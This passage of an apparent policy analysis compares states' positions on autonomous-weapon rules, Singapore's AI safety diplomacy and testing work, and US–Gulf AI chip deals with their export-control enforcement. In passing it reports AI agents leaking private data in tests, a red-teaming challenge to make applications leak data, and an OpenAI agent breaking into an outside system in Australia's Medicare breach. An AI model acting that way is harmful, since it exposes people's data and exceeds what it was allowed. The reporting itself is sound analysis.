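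NATO's defence guarantee does not explain Finland's and Estonia's positions well. A state that can count on allies can risk giving up more, but Finland urged agreement on critical functions in 2017 and signed the statement criticising the great powers in 2021, while it was still outside NATO. Estonia had belonged to NATO since 2004 and was the more sceptical of the two. Poland has the same guarantee and has abstained twice.

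**EU membership.** The EU has no common position to impose, because military policy belongs to its members and Idarand found them divided, with Austria wanting a ban and others strongly opposed. It has more definite influence through the European Defence Fund, which will not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over the decision to strike people. An Estonian robotics company that wants a grant has to design with that in mind, whatever its government thinks of a treaty. The EU can enforce this rule by refusing to fund a project, while none of the declarations in this comparison is enforceable.

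Membership may also explain why Estonia and three other EU members stopped abstaining in 2025. Ukraine, which wants to join, did the same. Poland did not, so membership isn't always enough to change a country's vote. Creutz thinks the countries on NATO's eastern edge abstained to keep every option open against Russia. That motive would apply to Estonia in 2025 as much as to Poland, so it doesn't explain why they voted differently.

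The **domestic industry** explanation fits the difference between Finland and Estonia better than the others do, since Idarand directly connects Estonia's interest in the rules to its robotics companies. It also fits Israel, whose Harpy munition circles over an area and attacks radar installations. *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018), a German working paper from the Federal Academy for Security Policy, already classed the Harpy as an autonomous weapon. A broadly defined ban could cover weapons that Israel has been selling for decades.

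But South Korea invests heavily in autonomous weapons, as Creutz notes, and still sponsors resolutions on military AI. Ukraine builds drones on an enormous scale. A government with such an industry has a reason to care how a treaty defines autonomous weapons. It can oppose the talks or join them to shape the text, and the industry's size is not enough to predict which it will do.

Combat use does not explain Israel's opposition well. An army that relies on a system in war has more to lose from new limits than one that is still planning to buy it, but Ukraine shows that this need not lead to opposition. The timing also fits poorly. Israel resisted a definition of autonomous weapons in 2017, long before the present war in Gaza. In December 2024, more than a year into that war and months after the reports about Lavender, it voted for the General Assembly's resolution on military AI. It changed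 sides only when the United States did.

Ukraine and Israel depend on different partners. Ukraine is seeking EU membership, needs European weapons and money, and bases its case against Russia on international law, so it has good reasons to be seen supporting rules. Israel depends mainly on the United States. This explanation is an inference from their situations, but unlike the four explanations, it fits Israel's change of vote.

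Israel also distrusts the General Assembly for reasons unrelated to AI. On the morning of the AI votes in December 2025, 177 states voted for a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, and only Israel and the United States voted against it. The Assembly also voted 145 to 6 for a text stressing the importance of Israel joining the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and opening its nuclear sites to inspectors. A government that regularly faces such majorities may resist giving the Assembly a larger role in any field of arms control. In its 2025 submission, Israel asked for a "non-politicized" discussion of military AI, which suggests that it expected a politicized one.

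Ukraine probably meant to support the text on autonomous weapons. That same morning, it joined Israel and the United States in opposing another resolution, on outer space, which 173 states supported. It was therefore present and willing to vote in a tiny minority.

### Is the Finnish position cheap?

Finland's proposal would ban very little that any army wants, because a commander has no use for a weapon that chooses its own objectives and is under nobody's control. China did something similar in 2018, when it supported a ban but defined the weapons as acting without human intervention throughout the task, having indiscriminate effects and learning on their own. Idarand observed that such a weapon would already be illegal, so the ban would be redundant and would leave out every other autonomous weapon. The same criticism applies to the first half of Finland's text. In the break-even calculation,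 Finland would be promising not to do something it never intended to do, so the promise would be worthwhile even if it influenced no one else.

The second half is more demanding because it covers the weapons that China's definition left out. Suppose Finland launches 100 drones at a tank column, jamming cuts every link, and 30 drones arrive after the tanks have left the assigned stretch of road (again, the figures are invented). Under Finland's footnote, the drones may not widen the search without human approval, which they cannot get while jammed, so they abort. An enemy's drones could keep searching. The requirement for foreseeable behaviour would also make it difficult to use a system that keeps learning in the field. Both restrictions would hurt a country that hopes to offset smaller numbers with better technology.

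How much the rules would restrict Finland depends on the phrase "appropriate levels of human involvement", which nobody has yet defined. It could mean an officer watching every attack or an officer who set the mission an hour earlier. Finland prefers the second, looser reading and is using its footnote to try to secure it in advance. If negotiators chose the stricter reading, Finland might find it had supported a rule against the drones it needs most. A government with that worry has good reason to help draft a treaty and to avoid promising in advance that it will accept one.

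Foreseeability, accountability and human involvement are central to Finland's second tier, and they are very close to the concepts that Israel does not want turned into legal rules. A question about how long an officer examined a target concerns strikes that have already happened for Israel, but only exercises and future wars for Finland. A new treaty would not normally apply to past attacks, but it would give critics a more precise standard for judging the next ones. Combat use may therefore help explain how strongly Israel resists particular wording, but it cannot explain Israel's change of vote in 2025.

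Finland asked for so little because it wanted the states that develop and use these weapons to join, as an agreement without them would have little practical effect. The United States, Russia and Israel still opposed binding rules in November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Finland's willingness to accept a political agreement may prove more useful, because the parties have not decided what legal form the instrument due in 2028 will take.

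## What does Singapore gain by leading on AI rules?

Finland helps draft rules on autonomous weapons partly to protect drones it may need against Russia. Singapore has no declared enemy and no frontier developer, so the rules it promotes would restrict little of what it does now. Even so, it has written principles for military AI, co-hosted a REAIM summit, tested AI systems with other governments, and brought American and Chinese scientists together to agree on research priorities.

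### Expertise, neutrality and hosting

A small foreign ministry cannot be influential on every subject, so it may do better to specialise. Political scientists call this niche diplomacy, and Andrew Cooper's edited book *Niche Diplomacy* (1997) studied how middle powers practised it after the Cold War. In earlier work, Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal distinguished between starting an initiative, building a coalition behind it, and running the institutions that result. A country can be good at one of these but not the others.

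A norm entrepreneur tries to persuade others to accept a new standard of conduct. Christine Ingebritsen's *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) argued that the Scandinavian countries, though militarily weak, had strengthened international standards on the environment, peacemaking and aid. It helped that they followed their own recommendations at home.

Expertise gives a small state influence if other governments need it and cannot easily get it elsewhere. A country with no AI researchers may adopt a foreign test of AI models because writing its own would take years. But such a test can go out of date within months, so the small state has to keep its expertise current.

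A neutral host is useful when two rivals want to talk but neither wants to attend the other's meeting. It can't help if one of them doesn't want to talk, and it may lose one side's trust if it comes to depend on the other. Hosting lets a government set the agenda, choose the guests and circulate the first draft. The guests can still ignore the text afterward, so somebody has to keep the work going between meetings.

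Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) suggested that a norm rarely spreads by its own momentum until about a third of all states accept it, including those whose absence would defeat its purpose. That is about 64 of the UN's members. The 2024 REAIM text came close to that number, but the A Coruña declaration fell well short, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

### Singapore's work on military AI

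Singapore announced four principles for defence AI in 2021, after consulting technologists, military planners, lawyers and policy officials. *Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, a government paper for the UN, explains them. "Responsible" means a system has a defined purpose and its developers and users are accountable for the outcome. "Reliable" means the armed forces test the system to a level that suits its use. A "robust" system can withstand hostile interference and has a well-documented design, and a "safe" one does not endanger the people and equipment around it. The principles do not ban any weapon or set a maximum error rate.

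Some signs suggest that the armed forces apply the principles. Singapore's defence technology agency is working with companies and universities on ways to verify autonomous systems, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*. Meanwhile, the armed forces have continued to adopt AI. *Singapore's Defence Ministry Partners with France's Mistral AI* (2025) describes a project to adapt the French company's language models for military planning and decision support. The UN submission gives no example of a system that the principles delayed or changed.

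In 2024 Singapore co-hosted the first REAIM consultations for Asia, while Chile, Türkiye and Kenya co-hosted meetings for Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Singapore also co-hosted the Seoul summit, where Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, said the consultations had helped turn the general call to action of 2023 into a more detailed Blueprint for Action. Its co-hosting is Singapore's best claim to have shaped a military text that many other governments accepted, but Ng did not point to any passage that came from Singapore. He also said Singapore endorsed the Blueprint because it matched existing national policy, so the endorsement required no change at home.

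In February 2025 the defence ministers of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, adopted a joint statement on AI, which Singapore's defence ministry described as the group's first on military AI (MINDEF, 2025). The ministers promised to promote accountable and responsible use, exchange information and share what they learned. "Responsible" is also the first of Singapore's four principles, but REAIM had already made the word common, so the overlap is weak evidence of Singaporean influence.

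Singapore has been more a participant than a leader on autonomous weapons. *Disarmament*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons "the most appropriate forum" and expresses hope that states will agree on the elements of an instrument. Any party can block an agreement in that group, including the countries whose weapons matter most.

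### Tests, research priorities and a playbook

Singapore has done more on civilian AI. Its designated AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, told a UN panel that the country takes part in joint tests run by the international network of government testers (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*).

In one joint test, Singapore and South Korea examined whether AI agents could do routine office and customer-service work without leaking private data. Singapore AI Safety Institute's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that across 12 tasks, an agent could finish the job correctly and still mishandle the data. A company that checked only whether its agent completed the work would miss this. The institute also organised a challenge in which participants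 from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. They found that the applications behaved inconsistently and had inadequate protections across languages.

Checking whether safeguards work in languages such as Malay or Thai is a sensible niche for a small state. Once one institute has built a good safety test, others can largely rely on it, so Singapore would gain little by repeating what larger institutes do. American and British testers have much less reason to test in these languages.

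The best-known initiative is the Singapore Consensus, an agreed list of priorities for technical research on AI safety. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the 2025 version, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account from the Singaporean side. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated it after a two-day conference in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Organisers drafted the text from existing research reviews, sent it to a steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds.

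The contributors are an unusual mix, with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Four of the 14 steering committee members work at institutions in Beijing or Shanghai. The contributors could agree partly because the text concentrates on research that rivals can share without losing an advantage. Bengio and colleagues compare this cooperation to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. The 2026 version adds a fourth research area, on helping society withstand AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had occurred despite prevention. It also comes with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and keeping the ability to interrupt it.

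The document does not commit anyone to anything. It describes itself as "not a policy document", and contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list places no obligation on OpenAI. A lack of research is also only part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

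Singapore has also aimed some of its work at governments with fewer resources. In September 2024 it launched an AI playbook with Rwanda, using examples from members of the Digital Forum of Small States, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states* (2024). The playbook collects practices that governments had already adopted, but the accounts of its launch are too early to show whether anyone has copied them. Singapore also chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which has produced a guide to AI ethics and extended it to generative AI. Teo says the members are now exploring a shared set of safety tests.

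Singapore's most ambitious attempt to shape what companies do is a proposed international standard for testing generative AI. According to Tao's *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (2026), it would set common methods for benchmarking (scoring systems on fixed tasks) and red teaming (trying to make a system misbehave). Different organisations could repeat and compare each other's results. More than 35 national standards bodies were due to discuss the proposal in Singapore in April 2026. Singapore ran workshops alongside the meeting, including one on AI standards for ASEAN states, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

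### Why Singapore does it

Singapore's officials most often explain their diplomacy by the country's size. A small trading state suffers when larger ones ignore the law, and the UN submission calls multilateral institutions "critical for the survival" of small states in particular. The record supports this explanation. Singapore became the convener of the UN's Forum of Small States more than 30 years ago, long before the current interest in AI, and the group now has about 108 members. But a general belief in international law does not explain why Singapore chose to devote so much effort to AI.

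Business interests better explain why Singapore leads on AI rules. In May 2026, Teo (2026) said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that Singapore could not outspend the largest investors in AI and would compete on trust instead. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) made a comparison with aviation, saying that Singapore builds no airliners but could not run a large airport without caring how manufacturers build them and airlines maintain them.

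These statements are good evidence of the motive but not of the result. Teo gave no example of a company or researcher who had moved to Singapore because of its safety work. A company might well value the country's courts, taxes and data cables far more than that work.

By helping to write AI testing standards, Singapore may also learn what they will require before other countries do, which would give local companies time to prepare. Singapore is launching a scheme to accredit private AI testers, and if the standard it has proposed became the international one, those testers would already know how to use it. No official gives these benefits as a reason for leading, so this motive is an inference, but Teo did say that governments without their own technical expertise could not judge the risks they were taking.

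Singapore's desire for room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing is harder to document because governments seldom announce such aims, so the evidence comes mainly from its conduct. Singapore was a founding signatory of the US-led Pax Silica, which MDDI, its digital ministry, described as cooperation for mutual benefit. When members of parliament asked in September 2026 about the Chinese-proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, MDDI replied that Singapore had been invited and would consider joining. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) adds that the government would weigh the invitation alongside its wider engagement with China.

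A conference on research priorities suits a country in that position because Chinese and American scientists can attend without either government joining the other's bloc. But Singapore's neutrality does not extend to defence. It signed a statement of intent with the United States on data and AI cooperation in 2024 and supports the US-led AI Partnership for Defence (MINDEF, 2025). Chinese military officials would therefore have less reason than Chinese scientists to regard Singapore as a neutral host.

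Singapore also worries about depending on technology it cannot inspect. Teo said policymakers might know little about how a foreign system worked when something went wrong. This concern became more urgent after the Medicare breach in Australia. In October 2026 the coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon to ask for immediate transparency and early warning of incidents, as AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," Shanmugam said.

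### The Netherlands, South Korea and Austria

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which others now attend. They hosted the first two and took the subject to the UN General Assembly.

The Dutch government also set up the expert commission whose report informed the A Coruña declaration. HCSS (2026), the Hague research centre that acts as the commission's secretariat, calls the declaration's reference to that report a direct contribution to policy. HCSS has an interest in claiming this influence, but it is easier to trace than any Singapore can point to in the Blueprint for Action. But the governments took up only the commission's less demanding recommendations.

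The summits also depend on somebody agreeing to host the next one. The A Coruña meeting took place later than planned, and RSIS thinks the process lost momentum during the delay. The meeting ended with no indication of whether there would be a fourth summit. Starting the summits gave the Netherlands and South Korea influence over the agenda, but they cannot keep the process going alone.

Austria works mainly by collecting votes. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the third year running. Stop Killer Robots lists 30 states that sponsored the text with Austria, and Singapore is not among them. 96 states attended the consultations that followed the previous year's resolution, but the new resolution did not arrange any more. Austria kept a very large majority for a text with modest demands. Its main achievement may be keeping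 the subject before a body where Russia has no veto.

Each kind of leadership depends on different people. Austria needs diplomats' votes and can succeed without the great powers. The Netherlands and South Korea need defence ministries to endorse practices for their own forces. Singapore needs companies and scientists from rival countries to attend its research meetings, so it has more reason than Austria to avoid a public fight with any of them.

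Some states have led on AI rules despite having threatening neighbours. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed North Korea and helped to found REAIM. Finland and Norway, which both border Russia, led a declaration in September 2026 that called for binding international oversight of frontier AI. Having no immediate enemy may still make it easier to lead, because a government can recommend limits without fearing that it will need the weapon next year. Austria, a neutral country surrounded almost entirely by NATO members, fits this explanation and asks for more than the others do.

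The threat a state faces seems to affect which AI rules it chooses to lead on. South Korea has promoted the responsible use of military AI, a position that lets it keep developing AI weapons. Finland and Norway's declaration concerns frontier models, which are built mostly by American and Chinese companies. With so few cases, this is only a plausible pattern, and a state without a declared enemy doesn't always choose the more demanding course. Singapore could sponsor Austria's resolution but has preferred the consensus talks in Geneva.

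### Reputation or influence?

A sceptic would say that Singapore gets a reputation for responsibility while nobody behaves differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conference costs Singapore 2 and attracts business worth 3. Singapore then has reason to hold it even if every guest ignores the result, so its continued hosting cannot show that the conferences change anyone's behaviour.

The sceptical view fits Singapore's own military conduct fairly well. Singapore endorsed a summit text that matched its existing policy, and its principles leave it free to buy the systems it wants. The view fits less well with civilian AI, where Singapore has passed a law that makes online services remove harmful images, including AI-generated ones, once notified. That duty does not extend to the developers of the models. Schwab and colleagues found the same tendency across the middle powers they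 studied. Only 22% of the provisions in their sample were in binding law, and the duties that did apply fell mostly on those who deploy or buy AI.

Singapore has recently begun to ask for commitments that go well beyond voluntary principles. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and perhaps a body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also thought it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Singapore joined Finland and Norway's declaration the same week. These positions don't refute the sceptic, because Singapore has no frontier developer and binding oversight would fall mainly on other countries'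 companies.

The better test is whether others act differently because of what Singapore did. One sign would be wording that appears first in a Singaporean draft and later in another government's law or an international text. The Asian consultations and the ASEAN guide may have produced such wording, but similarity alone would not prove Singapore's influence. Somebody would have to compare the drafts and show that the passage did not come from an earlier source.

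Teo mentioned offers to fund research projects that the Singapore Consensus had given priority. If funders pay for work they would otherwise have ignored, that would be another sign that the document has had an effect, even though it binds nobody.

The proposed testing standard could have a larger effect if standards bodies approve it and customers or regulators then insist on it. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that voluntary commitments can become firmer in this way, as shared methods become what the market expects. They also cite the objection that a company can prepare extra documents for a strict market but sell the same model everywhere. The standard would improve safety only if developers fixed what the tests reveal. Similarly, the joint test with South Korea would have clear influence if a developer changed its agent to stop the leaks.

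The request for early warning will be easier to judge. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If a developer told Singapore about a similar incident within a day or two, the government would have gained something valuable. Even then, OpenAI's embarrassment in Australia might explain the faster warning more than Singapore's diplomacy does.

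## What do the Gulf states promise in exchange for AI chips?

The United States can pressure the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to keep their promises because both countries want American AI chips. Their companies need permission from the US Commerce Department to buy the chips, and the department can refuse the next shipment if a buyer breaks its word. Singapore has far less power over OpenAI. It can ask for early warning of incidents but cannot make the company give it.

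Most of the Gulf states' promises are about keeping chips away from China, and few concern what the AI might do. Qatar has joined the US-led Pax Silica group and signed its declaration on protecting technology, but much less is public about its chip purchases than about the Emirati and Saudi deals, so those deals are the main evidence.

### From a Microsoft investment to a five-gigawatt campus

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the first to make such a bargain. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. In April 2024, after G42 had removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

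The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Both governments helped shape it, but it binds only the companies. Microsoft says the agreement holds them to American standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, technology exports, data protection, responsible use of AI, and customer checks. The Next Web adds that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

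Microsoft then imported chips for its own Emirati data centres. Licences from the Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, and the Trump administration approved another 60,400 in September 2025. The A100 is older and much weaker than the chips in the later deals, so these totals would be smaller if counted in those chips.

The US and UAE governments reached a deal in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus, starting with one gigawatt, that must meet "robust US security standards". In return for access to the technology, the UAE would invest in American digital infrastructure. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage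 faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

American companies were to get most of the chips. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that negotiators were discussing 500,000 advanced chips a year until 2027, with one-fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the Emirates. The first approvals, in October 2025, covered only American companies there, while G42's applications were still undecided, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

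G42 got its approval the following month, together with Humain, the Saudi state-owned AI company. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so each company could buy enough for about 70 megawatts.

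Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The approval covered less than 6% of those chips. Humain also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI, and in October 2026 it announced a smaller project with Nvidia, due to start before the end of the year.

| Project | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
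|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW, including a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE | Two buildings finished for the first 200 MW, not yet in service |
| G42's own chips | One-fifth of 500,000 a year, in the 2025 negotiations | Up to 35,000 approved in 2025; no licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Humain's Nvidia chips | 600,000 | Up to 35,000 approved in 2025 |
| Humain's October project with Nvidia | About 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, in phases | Due to start in the fourth quarter |

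The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts at the UAE-US AI campus in 2026. But in December, the two finished buildings, which account for 4% of the planned campus, were only entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

### How the United States enforces the promises

Enforcement begins with export controls. In July 2026 the Commerce Department rewrote its rules for the Emirates in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register. An exporter still needs a licence to send advanced AI chips there unless the final recipient and every user are on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It does not cover other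 state-owned companies or government contractors. A company must apply to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide.

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the Emirates joined a group of NATO countries and other allies, as the only member outside the international export control regimes. Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade, and the Saudi company Humain still needs the Commerce Department's approval case by case.

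The second step is control over who uses the chips. A place on the list does not override separate American bans on certain users and uses. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it operates, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by opening an office in Dubai. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that an exporter can also break the law by going ahead when it is aware of a high probability of a violation, so Nvidia has its own reason to check its customers.

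Someone then has to check whether the buyer is complying. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the Emirates. UAE Perspectives, a site that promotes the partnership, describes regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. These checks can confirm that the chips are still where they were installed, but a customer in Shenzhen could rent them over the internet.

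G42 is testing a system to close that gap. The embassy says the system, called a "common operating picture," uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and lets American partners see in real time who is using the chips. This is much closer to real verification than anything in the A Coruña declaration. But the system is a voluntary pilot, and the public accounts of it come from the Emirati government and an American official who supports it. Less is known about Humain. It must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," but the Commerce Department had not published them when the Middle East Institute wrote about them in January 2026.

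The last step is the threat to withhold the next delivery, which weakens as fewer deliveries remain and disappears after the final one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host expects four more deliveries, each worth 10 to it, and could earn 6 by secretly renting its chips to a banned customer. If the supplier catches the host and stops all four deliveries, the host loses 40, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 15%. With one delivery left, the host would lose only 10, and cheating is worthwhile if that chance is below 60%.

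The final delivery may never come, because new chips soon outperform old ones and a host that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying. The United States has also set 6 April 2027 as the date when G42 and Core42 lose their licence-free access and must apply to keep it, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define this phrase.

G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report described by The Next Web. They have made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment. If the sale went ahead, the UAE would secure its supply of chips by giving up control of the company that was supposed to own them.

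The system works only if the US government wants to enforce it. An investor linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company belonging to the Trump family, shortly before the president took office. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee lists at least ten later policy actions that benefited the Emirates and suggests corruption. Jacob Helberg of the State Department denied to Congress that the stake had won the country its chips, saying that the administration wants to export them anyway. The Next Web notes that there has been no finding of misconduct. Even without misconduct, an administration that wants the sales and the investment might be slow to punish a violation.

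For now, the executive branch decides on licences, but Congress could make enforcement less dependent on the administration. Hancock reports that in November lawmakers were trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act.

### Plenty of security, very little safety

A promise to keep chips and models from China is a security promise, whereas a safety promise would restrict what the host or its customers do with AI. For example, the Emirates could refuse to host a model until an independent institute had tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They could also require any company that uses the campus to report it within two days if one of the company's agents breaks into an outside computer system, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia.

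The published Gulf agreements contain neither duty. The 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 comes closest because it covers "responsible AI", but in its account Microsoft doesn't say what this requires the companies to do. The 2025 framework mentions efforts to deploy AI infrastructure responsibly but gives no detail. Microsoft, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university have also set up a foundation to research and promote responsible AI. The foundation may produce useful work, but it places no limit on the campus.

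The Commerce Department mentions only security and reporting when it describes its conditions, though these are unpublished and might include some safety rules. The known parts of the Emirati system also focus on security and reporting. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* names one of the standards, NIST SP 800-53. It is an American catalogue of measures for protecting information systems, so an operator could follow all of it while running a dangerous model.

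Security does contribute something to safety, because a thief who copied a powerful model could remove its safeguards. Preventing such theft depends mostly on the least secure site that holds the model. The tracking system could also be useful if governments ever agreed to limit large training runs, since a host that already recorded every workload would be much easier to inspect. The Emirates and the United States currently have no such limit.

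The July rule loosened restrictions on military technology. It allows the Emirati armed forces to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, and it lifts some controls on American support for missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, though many of the items themselves still require authorisation. The Commerce Department justified the change partly by citing the Emirates' "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. So the Emirates gained better access to chips through its promises about China and its help against Iran, and the rule does not require its forces to restrain their use of AI.

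### How much hedging is left?

The Emirates once had more room to deal with both the United States and China. G42's licences were controversial in Washington mainly because of its links to China, and officials feared that it would serve Chinese customers. G42 has since given up Huawei's equipment, and Helberg told Congress in February that, to the best of his knowledge, it had cut its Chinese ties. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba has said that the Emirates are "not hedging" between the two countries.

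Both countries still want models of their own. The Emirates has its Falcon models, and Humain has built products on its Arabic model Allam, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). A domestic model is useful if access to foreign ones is cut off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both for everyone until the controls ended. A national model would have kept running in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh during the suspension, but owning chips would not have kept Anthropic's models available there.

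A country that trains its own AI model on American chips gains only partial independence. Brookings notes that a Japanese project to train its own models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips remains exposed to American export rules. Humain has spread its purchases a little and now also uses AMD chips in its data centres, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. This protects it against a shortage at Nvidia but not against US government restrictions, because AMD is also American.

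Washington may also be becoming less willing to let countries join both American-led and Chinese-led groups. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would tell governments they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Saudi Arabia has not joined Pax Silica, so at least on paper it has a little more freedom than the Emirates or Qatar.

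The chip deals seem to have won the United States little support from the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in UN votes on AI. On 1 December 2025, 12 days after the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain, the General Assembly voted on two resolutions about military AI and autonomous weapons. The Emirates did not join the United States in opposing them, although it had tied its AI plans most closely to American technology. Saudi Arabia abstained, as it had a year earlier, before Humain existed.

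Saudi Arabia does not seem to have explained its abstentions publicly. The United Nations summary of the December 2025 meeting records the votes but no Saudi statement. Saudi Arabia may want to remain free to buy autonomous weapons while it faces Iran and the Houthis, but the United Arab Emirates also faces Iran and votes differently. It would fit the record better if Saudi Arabia simply preferred to avoid commitments in either direction, though this explanation comes close to restating the votes.

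### Leverage or dependence?

Chatham House says the Emirates joined the American side from a position of strength, as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The Emirates does have things American companies need. The US government values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A developer that needs Gulf money and electricity has a reason to listen to Gulf governments.

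American companies will also be tenants. Of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October project, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Moving chips is expensive once they are installed, so the host could then raise its charges or delay a permit.

This leverage is mostly in the future, though. The Abu Dhabi campus has 200 megawatts built but none in service, so no developer depends on it yet. Humain needs tenants at least as much as they need it. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reported in September that Humain was looking for billions in outside capital and might struggle to find customers. In October, Humain announced the first customer for its planned campus at Neom.

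G42 seems to have less bargaining power than OpenAI and Microsoft because it would have worse options if the deal collapsed. OpenAI and Microsoft would lose a site and an investor, but they could build elsewhere. G42 would have to return to the Chinese suppliers it gave up, and it would be left with half-empty buildings and a power system planned around them. The terms G42 has accepted also suggest that it is the weaker side. It removed Huawei's equipment, then offered to let American officials monitor its clusters, and may now sell control of the company, all in exchange for permission that expires in April.

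The Gulf states have used the leverage of their money and energy to get more chips sooner. Neither government has publicly used that leverage to demand safety tests or prompt incident reports from the developers it hosts. Singapore has far less to offer, but it has at least asked for early warning. Governments that compete to host developers and still need US approval have little reason to add their own conditions, particularly while American officials are urging partners not to restrict AI.

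### Data centres within Iran's reach

Hosting AI for American companies also creates a military risk. Iran has threatened the $30 billion Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. In September, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the Emirates was replacing its single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. But the builders have finished the first two buildings at the original campus, so the change must mainly affect later phases.

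Spreading the chips across more sites would reduce the damage from any one missile, but it would also add buildings to guard and places to inspect, making the promises about China harder to check. If the tracking system works as the embassy describes, the number of sites should matter less.

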